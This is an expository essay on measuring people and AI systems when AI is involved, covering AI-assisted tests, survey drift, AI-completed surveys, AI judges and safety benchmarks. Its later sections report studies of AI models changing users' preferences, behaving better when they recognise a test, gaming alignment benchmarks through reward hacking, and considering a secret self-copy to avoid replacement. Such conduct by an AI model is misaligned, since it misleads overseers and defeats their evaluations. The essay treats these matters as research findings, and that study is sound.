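Test makers have faced this problem before. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that the SAT, an American college admissions test, began permitting calculators in 1994. The National Assessment of Educational Progress went further and sorted its mathematics questions by whether a calculator helps with them. A pupil with a calculator must still decide what to compute, whereas an AI assistant can often complete the whole task.

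Peh and colleagues describe the consequence with a formula. Let F be the probability that a candidate can do the human part of a task, and let c be the probability that simply copying the AI's answer succeeds. If candidates who cannot do the human part copy, the probability of success is

P = c + (1 − c)F.

The task then provides only 1 − c/P times as much statistical information about the candidate as a task on which copying never works. If c and F are both 0.5, P is 0.75 and the task provides a third of the information, so a test would need three times as many such tasks to be equally precise. Test makers also have to re-estimate c whenever they change the AI model.

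Gui proposes *bounded AI mediation*, in which every candidate uses the same assistant, with fixed limits on what it may do and a record of each exchange. For example, candidates could write a short argument based on two articles and correct two errors planted in an AI summary of one of them. The assistant would explain words and point out incoherent passages but would not write the argument. Nobody has validated such a test yet.

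Adding AI skills to English tests could also be unfair, because international students would have to meet a requirement that their native-speaking classmates, who don't take these tests, would not. Gui would keep the unaided test but report its result under a narrower name, "unaided academic English proficiency", and require separate evidence for any claim about work with AI.

### Detecting a change in the concern

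The most direct way to detect drift is to study the activity again. For English tests, researchers can collect course assignments, ask lecturers what they expect, and have students keep logs of how they read and write. They need to do this separately for each discipline, because law and chemistry students may use AI for different things.

Experts can then compare the activity with the test. In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple index for such reviews. If n of N experts call the skill in an item essential, the index is

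(n − N/2) / (N/2).

Suppose nine of ten lecturers call writing a timed essay without help essential. The index is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. If only four do some years later, it falls to −0.2, even if the essay scores are as reliable as ever. But rating existing items cannot show what is missing, so the researcher should first ask the lecturers to list what students now have to do, then look for anything on the list that no item covers.

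Researchers studying wellbeing have no course assignments to collect, so they have to ask people what they are thinking of when they answer survey questions. They do this in *cognitive interviews*. The University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviewing* describes these as in-depth interviews with a small, deliberately chosen group, which survey designers traditionally use to find faulty questions before a survey begins.

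Fabian and colleagues interviewed people in the United Kingdom about life satisfaction for 30 to 60 minutes each. They asked respondents what 0 and 10 meant to them, what would move their answer by a point, and whether they would have given the same number at other times in their lives. A later version of the paper, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, reports that the sample was 100 people and that many of them do not use the top of the scale.

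Two of the interviews show how similar scores can follow different kinds of change. A woman with severe long COVID rated her life at 7 because she could work part-time again and walk her dog for 20 minutes. She thought she would also have given a 7 or 8 in 2019, when she was running half marathons, but she described the two scales as "totally different", which makes this a case of rescaling. Another person gave an 8 or 9 to a life that was nothing like the one they had wanted when they were younger. Fabian and colleagues interpret this as a change in what the person wants, with the numbers still standing for the same amount of satisfaction. They note that the scores alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

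The interviews also showed that people took the question to cover different periods of their lives. Thirty-eight percent judged their lives as they were at the time, 12 percent judged their whole lives, and the rest used periods from a few days to decades. Older people were more likely to judge their whole lives, and some of them said they would give a lower number for the present alone. A person's score could therefore stay high in old age partly because she has begun to rate her whole life instead of the present.

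But people do not always know why they chose a number. One man mentioned health only later in the interview and said he was trying to work out what had gone through his mind. Fabian and colleagues also chose their sample for variety, so their percentages do not describe the British population.

Revising a questionnaire after such interviews does not guarantee comparable averages. Menold (2025, *Effect of Cognitive Pretests on Measurement Invariance and Reliability*) randomly gave refugees either the original or the revised version of three quality-of-life questionnaires. Overall, the revisions improved reliability and made the loadings more alike across languages, but the results were mixed for scalar invariance, which is needed to compare averages.

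### An experiment on value change

AI might also change what people value. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether one short conversation could do this. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in the city one's partner likes. Each dilemma set personal interests against ties to other people.

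Before writing their advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

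After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in one third of a standard values questionnaire, the PVQ-RR. It describes people with various goals, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues combined the answers into one score:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence)/10.

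Self-enhancement includes achievement and power, conservation includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence is concern for others and the wider world. Each is weighted by its number of questions. A person who rates everything half a point higher gets the same score, because the extra half points cancel out. The three parts of the questionnaire had averages that differed by up to 0.37 points on some values, about as large as the effect the researchers found. The researchers therefore varied the order of the parts and adjusted for the differences.

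Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the rise came from self-enhancement, and participants did not report caring much less about others. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 and were no longer significant.

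The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so the extra time to think may have caused some of the shift. The questionnaire also cannot show whether participants came to care more about success or just had it on their minds. A survey given right after a chat may not capture people's usual answers, and asking them again the next day would be a useful check. The experiment does not show what happens to people who have such conversations every day for years. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a 30-minute exercise meant to change people's values still had an effect four weeks later.

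### Whose standard should count

Suppose a woman used to spend most evenings with friends, and seeing them was what she cared about most. Two years later she spends most evenings with a chatbot, and what she cares about most is feeling understood. With invented numbers, her two ways of life might score as follows:

| | By her earlier values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier life | 7 | 4 |
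| Later life | 5 | 8 |

In an ordinary survey, she rates each life by the values she holds at the time, so her score rises from 7 to 8. Her score falls from 7 to 5 if both lives are judged by her earlier values, and rises from 4 to 8 if both are judged by her later ones. More data could make each number more precise but could not show which comparison is right. Some methods implicitly choose one, such as the then-test, which compares the 4 with the 8 and so adopts her later values. A cautious rule would count a change as an improvement only if it raised the score under both sets of values, and it would give no verdict here.

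Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives one reason to distrust the later values. The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called preferences *adaptive* if people stop wanting what they cannot have through a process they are not aware of, and he distinguished this from deliberately changing what one wants. If the woman lost interest in friends only after they had stopped calling, her 8 may partly reflect resignation. Inviting her out again would partly test this. If her interest returned at once, her loss of interest was probably adaptive. If she declined, she might still be resigned, or her values might really have changed.

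The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to be content with very little, so their survey answers understate how badly off they are. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about one widow in forty, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

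Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, concluded that governments should check whether people have certain central opportunities, regardless of whether they say they miss them. Her list includes bodily health and the ability to live with and care about others. On this view, a city should check whether the woman has people she could turn to, even if she is satisfied without them. Critics object that such a list imposes its author's values. Nussbaum answers that people only need to have the opportunities and may choose not to use them. That makes the list less intrusive, but somebody still has to decide what belongs on it. Also, a chatbot at first adds an option, so the argument from adaptive preferences applies only if human company becomes harder to find, perhaps because the woman's friends have turned to chatbots too.

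L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) casts doubt on the earlier values as well. Paul, also a philosopher, imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but a human cannot know what it is like, and becoming a vampire would change what the person wants. Paul thinks having a first child can be similar. In such cases the 5 in the table would be a guess about a life the woman did not know. Her later 8 would not settle the matter either, because she may approve of the new life only because it changed what she wants, as with the vampires. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This argument is weak for most uses of chatbots, because people can try one for a week and stop, but it is stronger for someone who grows up with an artificial companion.

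### When the AI system causes the change

An AI system can change the preferences people use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. By his original preferences, each conspiracy video is worth −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, each is worth 100. If each video is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three videos total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore does best by converting him.

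Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and found a flaw in each:

| Name | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Can reward the system for changing them |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Gives the system free rein to change them |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Can lock the person in or make her miserable later |
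| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, which the system may not influence | May allow little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic | Those at the present moment, without planning ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
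| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the problem with going by a person's initial preferences. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he became one, he would hate it. An assistant that served only his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

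Satisfaction surveys usually measure users' final preferences, since users answer after the system has affected them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this, because people rate an answer after reading it. A developer who trains a companion chatbot on the woman's later satisfaction has therefore already decided that her later values count.

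Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe welcome influence. Suppose a boy dislikes reading, and a tutoring program gets him to love it. The numbers could be the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first book and 100 for each one after. Most people would approve of the tutoring program and object to the conspiracy videos, so their judgment must depend on something other than these numbers.

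### The case for accepting new values

Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and not bad in itself. Priorities change as people age and from one generation to the next. Schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A measure that always used the earlier standard would count many of these changes as losses. It would also count it as a loss when a woman who grew up believing that girls should not study changed her mind. The person in the British interviews who was happy with an unplanned life had no obvious reason to defer to their younger self.

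One of Kanwal and Tran's tests for acceptable change is *reflective endorsement*. People pass if, looking back, they would not have preferred a different course that was readily available. This respects people's right to change their minds, but Bob might pass after his conversion because he would look back as a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including that the system does not manipulate people and that their values rest on sound beliefs. Bob would probably fail those, but the boy who learned to love reading would pass.

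Researchers can collect evidence on these conditions, which concern how the change came about. They can find out whether the woman understood what the chatbot was, whether her friends were still available, and whether the developer had trained it on a score that rises when people stop wanting human company. If she was well informed and still had friends to call, her later 8 deserves more weight. People may still disagree about how much, so a researcher should publish all three results from her table: the gain of 1, the loss of 2 and the gain of 4. Researchers have to collect some of the evidence at the start of the study, when participants can still say what they want from their lives and how they would rate a life with a chatbot for company.

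## When AI answers the survey or scores the data

A city's loneliness figures can change even if residents are as lonely as before and understand every question the same way. This can happen if some residents let ChatGPT fill in the form, a chatbot asks the questions, or a language model scores what people write.

### Answers that no person gave

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a paper in the journal PNAS about an AI agent he had built to take online surveys. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that the agent got past nearly all existing checks for fake respondents. Its answers were consistent with each other and with an invented person's background. Such agents can also infer a researcher's hypothesis and supply data that confirm it. Survey researchers had long taken a coherent answer as a sign of a human respondent, an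 assumption Westwood calls "no longer tenable" in his abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

By Westwood's calculation, 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The numbers are small because the polls were close. If 735 of 1,500 respondents favor one candidate and 720 the other, 16 extra answers reverse the lead. An average is harder to move:

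shift in the mean = q × (mean of AI answers − mean of human answers),

where q is the share of answers that come from AI. If 52 fake answers join 1,500 real ones and average 2 points higher, the mean rises by only 0.07.

Estimates of q vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a survey company's panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second kind, an agent that was given the link. One co-author works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it.

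Many survey takers seem to use AI to help with their answers. Zulkey (2024) reports that a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions, though not necessarily every time. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though people also do this for other reasons. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used a stricter criterion, comparing keystrokes with the submitted text for 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025, and found that about 9 percent had probably not typed their own answers.

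The best evidence on agents that take the whole survey comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five most effective tests. Commercial agents with simple instructions all failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If every agent fails and 2.4 percent of people do, the share of agents on that service is (41 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or about 40 percent. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person.

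These figures could be too high, because people at home may look things up or paste text. They could also be too low, because one designer who knew the tests built an agent that was never detected. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so using it to earn the fee would lose money, but someone who wanted to sway a poll might accept the cost.

An earlier study found less AI use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier surveys. Still, both studies found by far the most suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk.

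Zhang and colleagues also showed that such answers can distort a result. Removing the flagged responses from the Mechanical Turk sample lowered the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI in surveys from 2.33 to 1.22. Part of that difference may reflect real opinion, since people who send an agent to take a survey presumably see little wrong with it.

### How AI answers affect a scale

Invariance tests can fail to detect synthetic respondents. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) compared real people's answers with those of a small GPT-4o model impersonating about 300 Britons in each of four studies. Configural and metric invariance held, and scalar invariance also held for two newly written scales, but the distributions and variances of the scores differed markedly.

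Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. Each synthetic respondent used less of the scale than a person would, with a standard deviation across answers of 0.79 instead of 1.19. A regression fitted to the synthetic answers predicted real employees' answers worse than guessing the average. The models also produced significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. A simple classifier could tell each model's sample from the human one almost perfectly, though finding a few synthetic respondents in a mostly human sample would be harder. Checking the distribution of answers may therefore reveal a problem that fit indices miss.

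AI use can raise or lower Cronbach's alpha. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that synthetic answers tend to be too coherent, which raises it. In the keystroke study, the flagged participants answered questionnaire scales less consistently than others, perhaps because they used AI for the open questions and rushed through the rest. The study's simulations suggest that such participants can make an experiment's effects look 10 percent smaller. To detect an effect that much smaller, researchers need at least 1/0.9² = 1.23 times as many people.

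Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) evaluated three ways to remove these respondents: trap questions about unlikely behavior, automated prescreening by a fraud-detection company, and matching respondents to a voter file. None of the three is an easy fix. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that the problem almost disappears in face-to-face surveys. But a city that replaces its online survey with home visits also changes how it measures loneliness, because people may admit less to an interviewer than they would online.

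### A chatbot that asks the questions

*Equivalence of chatbot and paper-and-pencil versions* tested whether a chatbot could administer the De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale, which has six statements such as "I miss having people around me". Students at a Spanish university first completed it on paper in a classroom. Over the next four days they answered it again at home, speaking to a voice assistant called Serena that asked everyone the same questions in the same order. Of 154 students, 108 finished both versions.

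The average score was 2.97 on paper (standard deviation 1.49) and 3.05 with the chatbot. Failing to find a significant difference would not show that the versions are equivalent, because a small study can miss a large difference. In an *equivalence test*, researchers set the largest difference they would tolerate, and the versions pass if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

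The study's limit for equivalence is ±0.12, and the interval for paper scores minus chatbot scores is −0.305 to 0.143. The interval extends beyond the limit at both ends, so the versions did not pass the equivalence test, although the study concludes that they are equivalent. Chatbot scores could be 0.3 points (0.2 standard deviations) higher than paper scores, as large as the false improvement in the earlier city example. Even if the versions were identical, the study would have needed roughly 900 students for an 80% chance of passing.

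The study describes its limit as 20 percent. If that meant 20 percent of the average paper score, the limit would be ±0.59 and the versions would pass the test. But that limit would also allow a shift of 0.4 standard deviations.

Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.76, so students who scored as lonelier on the paper version usually did so with the chatbot too. But a correlation cannot show whether the averages are comparable. The paper version always came first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effects of being at home or answering a second time. It also did not compare the loadings and intercepts of the two versions.

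The chatbot Serena followed a fixed script. A newer chatbot might rephrase a question or console someone between items, so respondents would no longer all be answering the same questionnaire. A companion chatbot that asks its own user about loneliness may also remind that person of its company just before they answer.

### AI judges that credit failed work

Developers who test AI agents on thousands of tasks often have a second language model judge the results. The judge reads a record of what the agent did and decides whether it succeeded. If a customer-service agent politely confirms a booking that did not go through, the judge may count the attempt as a success. The *false-pass rate* is the share of failed attempts that a judge marks as successful.

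Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured the false-pass rate on customer-service tasks where a program could check the true outcome. The rate was 17.3 percent for a judge with general instructions and 11.5 percent for a judge with a rubric that the researchers had developed from attempts with known outcomes. The difference comes from three attempts, so it could easily be chance. The agent and the judge were the same small model, and a larger judge might do better.

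Quinn and colleagues consider a false pass worse than a false fail, because a false pass can put a broken agent into service, while a false fail only costs another attempt. For a reported average, both errors matter. If s is the true success rate, F the false-pass rate and M the share of successes that the judge misses, then

reported success rate = F + (1 − F − M) × s.

The judge's false-pass rate, F, works like an intercept, and 1 − F − M works like a loading, where M is the share of successes the judge misses. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40 percent of its tasks and the judge misses 10 percent of the successes. If the false-pass rate is 17.3 percent, the reported success rate is 46 percent. If the developer switches to a judge with the same miss rate but a false-pass rate of 11.5 percent, the reported success rate falls to 43 percent, although the agent is the same.

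Changing the version of an AI judge changes the measuring instrument, like replacing the questions in a survey. Human raters can drift too, but a model update can change every score at once. Developers can also update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe a test in which several GPT models sorted 10,000 congressional bills by policy area, using various prompts. The researchers then related the labels to facts about each bill, such as its sponsor's party. The estimated relationships varied in size and statistical significance depending on the model and prompt, and some changed sign.

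A developer can measure the effect of a model update by having the old and new versions score the same stored cases. This shows how much their scores differ but not which version is closer to the truth. A vote among several models is not a reliable fix, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of benchmarks that Dell and Rambachan cite, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected by chance.

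### Correcting AI scores with a human-scored sample

If people score a small random sample of the cases, a researcher can estimate the model's average error and remove it:

corrected mean = mean AI score over all cases + mean of (human score − AI score) in the sample.

Suppose 10,000 residents describe their social lives in a few sentences, and a model rates how well connected each person is on a scale from 0 to 10. The model's mean score is 7.2. Trained staff score 200 randomly chosen descriptions, and their scores average 0.6 points lower than the model's scores for the same descriptions. The corrected mean is 7.2 − 0.6 = 6.6.

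The standard error is approximately

√(variance of AI scores/10,000 + variance of the differences/200).

If the AI scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the differences between human and AI scores have one of 1.2, the standard error is 0.087, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6.4 to 6.8. If the city used only human scores, also with a standard deviation of 2, it would need to have more than 500 descriptions scored to get the same precision. The AI scores help only if they match the human scores fairly closely. If the differences vary more than the human scores do, the city should ignore the model and use the average of the 200 human scores.

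The correction works only if the human scores are valid and the sample is random and recent. It brings the AI average into line with the human one, so any mistakes the staff make carry over. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue that validation should rest on explicit criteria, whether people or machines apply them. For example, the city's staff would need a written rule on whether a chatbot counts as a connection.

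The sample must be random. Suppose the model scores most residents correctly but scores the 30 percent who mention a chatbot 2 points too high. The average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. If the staff choose only descriptions that are easy to score, and none of these mentions a chatbot, they will find no error. Even with a random sample, subtracting 0.6 from every score corrects only the overall average. Residents who mention a chatbot would still score 1.4 points too high and everyone else 0.6 too low, so comparing the two groups requires a separate correction for each.

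A correction can also go out of date. If 60 percent of residents mention a chatbot a year later and nobody's social life has changed, the mean AI score rises to 7.8. If the city still used last year's correction, it would report 7.2 instead of 6.6, showing an improvement that never happened.

A city with only an old human-scored sample has to assume that something stayed the same. Suppose 30 percent of residents were lonely when staff checked the model, which flagged 90 percent of the lonely and 10 percent of the others, or 34 percent of everyone. It now flags 26 percent. There are two ways to estimate how many residents are lonely now:

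| What the city assumes has not changed | Estimated share who are lonely now |
|---|---|
| How often the model flags lonely and other people | (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 20 percent |
| How likely flagged and unflagged people are to be lonely | 0.26 × 0.794 + 0.74 × 0.045 = 24 percent |

Dell and Rambachan show that both assumptions can hold only if the true share has not changed or the model makes no errors. Millsap found a similar conflict between measurement invariance and prediction invariance. Dell and Rambachan suggest starting with the first assumption if the thing being measured produces the data, as when loneliness shapes what people write, and with the second if the data only help predict it. In their test on forest cover in Uganda, predictions from satellite images became less accurate the further in time they were from the data used to build the model. Having people score a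 new sample is therefore safer than relying on either assumption.

Human scoring corrects the model's errors in reading the descriptions, but it cannot recover what residents would have written themselves. Zulkey notes that AI-written survey answers tend to be "suspiciously nice". If a lonely man lets ChatGPT write a cheerful account of his week, the model and the staff may both give it an 8, so comparing their scores would show no error.

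## Safety scores and incident counts

Researchers also give AI models questionnaires about themselves. They ask a model what it would do in a risky situation, or give it a test written for people, and treat the answers as evidence of its character. The groups to compare are then people and AI models, or one model and its successor.

### A personality test for people and GPT-4

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) compares how one item of a standard personality test works in people and in GPT-4. Respondents rate the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness and no more than 0.22 on any other trait. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole 60-item test a hundred times, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25,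 about the same as its loading on neuroticism (0.24). Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to the item and 6 percent in GPT-4's.

Either the item works differently in GPT-4, or GPT-4 has no such trait. Sühr and colleagues argue that in either case the item is useless for measuring the model's personality.

The comparison is less strict than the usual invariance tests because it uses standardized loadings, which shrink when a trait varies less. A hundred runs of one model are a bit like one person taking the test a hundred times. If the variance in open-mindedness across those runs were only 12 percent of the variance across people, the standardized loading would fall from 0.60 to 0.25 even if the item worked identically in both. GPT-4's answers did vary little. It gave the same answer every time to 18 items, which the researchers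 had to drop. But low variation does not easily explain why the loading on conscientiousness went from 0.04 to −0.21. In an earlier study, the same group increased the variation by having models play different personas and still found no invariance.

Similar averages are even weaker evidence that a model resembles people. On this test's scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores on the five traits are between 2.89 and 3.66. Half of the items for each trait are reversed, so a model that answers "agree a little" to everything gets 4 points on half of them and 2 on the rest. Its average on each trait is 3, which is within the range of people's averages.

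The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A ten-point gain in law therefore raises a model's average almost six times as much as a ten-point gain in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason to call the model that improved in law more intelligent than the one that improved in chemistry. They accept that benchmarks can rank models trained on the same data, but a ranking doesn't require the scores to measure any particular trait.

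### Answers about scenarios and behavior as an agent

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation in a few sentences and have the model choose an action. In one item from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers reveal little about how the same model behaves as an agent. An agent is a model inside a *scaffold*, software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and stores its notes.

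Using the answers to judge an agent requires two assumptions. The model's answers must carry over to its behavior inside a scaffold, and its behavior must carry over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first and describe four differences that could make it false:

- Inputs: a questionnaire states the morally relevant facts, while an agent may have to find them among emails and files.
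- Outputs: a questionnaire usually offers a few options, while an agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- Interaction: a questionnaire usually ends after one answer, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts.
- Processing: a scaffold adds memory and planning.

They illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that could copy itself to avoid being replaced. The questionnaire version mentions the planned replacement and the chance to make a secret copy, then asks whether the model would make one. The agent version gives the model a workspace that doesn't mention copying. It contains chat about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's software update.

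Some of the evidence comes from studies of capability. In one, a better scaffold raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7 percent to 74 percent. This shows that scaffolds change what models can do, but it doesn't show that they change how models tend to behave. Studies of harmful behavior are more relevant. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another experiment, after researchers gave a misbehaving model standard training with human feedback, it behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks.

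The best reply is that a questionnaire can be useful without reproducing the real situation. Answering an extraversion questionnaire differs from attending a party in the inputs, outputs, interaction and thinking involved, but psychologists accept the questionnaire if people who score higher behave in a more extraverted way. Suppose three models carry out 2, 5 and 10 percent of harmful requests in a chat, and 20, 35 and 60 percent as agents. The chat scores badly understate the danger but rank the models correctly. Much of the evidence against questionnaires is about differences in level like these, and doesn't show whether the ranking holds.

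Early evidence on whether psychological tests transfer to AI models is discouraging. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Jung and colleagues gave models tests of sexism, racism and morality. They compared the models' rankings on the tests with their rankings on practical tasks and concluded that the tests do not transfer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in ordinary chats. It may also become valid for agents if researchers can show that it works, for instance by testing it on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. The questionnaire has some validity if these models score differently from well-behaved ones; otherwise, it does not measure the tendency in question. Even a questionnaire that passes this test might miss a model that hides its tendencies.

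### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark that worked for one generation of models can stop working for the next because its items have become too easy. In *item response theory*, a common way to model test answers, the chance that a model passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level and b is the item's difficulty. Suppose θ measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and it rises from 3 to 4. On blunt requests with a difficulty of 0, the pass rate goes from 95 to 98 percent. On well-disguised requests with a difficulty of 3, it goes from 50 to 73 percent. A benchmark of blunt requests would barely register the improvement, and it would barely register an equally large decline from 4 to 3.

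Easy items cause more trouble when developers use a test to rule out a dangerous ability, because a model with a perfect score could be just above the danger level or far above it. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have reached the ceiling of the company's best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research, and the company is now noticeably less confident in rating that risk as low.

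The usual remedy is to add harder items and keep some of the old ones as anchors. But developers may have trained newer models on the old items, deliberately or because the items were on the internet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. School tests have the same problem when students are coached on the anchor items. If the benchmark was part of the reward, gaming it is a form of reward hacking.

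AI researchers have an advantage over schools here. Nobody can give this year's test to the fourth-graders of 1994, but a developer who has kept an old model can run it on new items. Suppose an older model predates both the published items and a fresh set, and the shares of safe answers are as follows:

| | Published items | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Newer model | 90 percent | 72 percent |

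The older model's results suggest that the two sets are equally difficult. The newer model has therefore improved by about 12 points, and the other 18 points on the published items probably come from familiarity with them. Testing several older models would make this more certain, since two sets can be equally hard for one model but not for another. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose generating new scenarios for each round of testing. That would prevent memorization, but the new scenarios would still need a link to the old ones before anyone could compare scores.

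### Safety scores that follow capability

In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including those for benchmarks of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as safer without having done any safety work, which is what the title refers to. More capable models did worse, however, on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

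Agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. Sühr and colleagues point out that if scores on several tests of "intelligence" rise together, the common cause may be the amount of computing power used in training. Safety benchmarks could agree for the same reason.

The matching check is a regression of safety scores on capability. Suppose that, among older models,

expected safety score = 40 + 0.5 × capability score,

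and that models typically fall within 4 points of this line. A new model has a capability score of 80, compared with 60 for its predecessor, so its expected safety score rises from 70 to 80. If it scores 81, its developer has no evidence of progress beyond the gain in capability. If it scores 92, something else has changed, such as the safety training or the model's familiarity with the test.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that gives advice on drug doses has to know the right doses to be safe, so a test of that kind of safety should partly measure knowledge. In a test of whether models deceive their users, however, score differences caused by knowledge are what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation from something the test isn't meant to measure. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid,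 since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

### Comparing test results with real use

Some models behave better when they recognize a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better for this reason or because of better training.

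A developer can check whether a test predicts a model's behavior in real use by comparing the two. Suppose an older model broke a safety rule in 2 percent of test conversations and 0.1 percent of real ones. A newer model breaks it in 0.2 percent of test conversations. If the 20 to 1 ratio still held, the developer would expect violations in 0.01 percent of real conversations, or about 5 in a sample of 50,000. If she finds 40, the test has become a poorer guide to real behavior, or people now use the model for riskier things. Comparing conversations on the same kinds of tasks would help show which explanation is right.

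The check requires large samples. If a developer finds no violations among n conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence), so she needs 30,000 clean conversations to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. She will probably have an AI judge read them. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will produce about 50 false alarms in the sample of 50,000, so people need to check whatever it flags.

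### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

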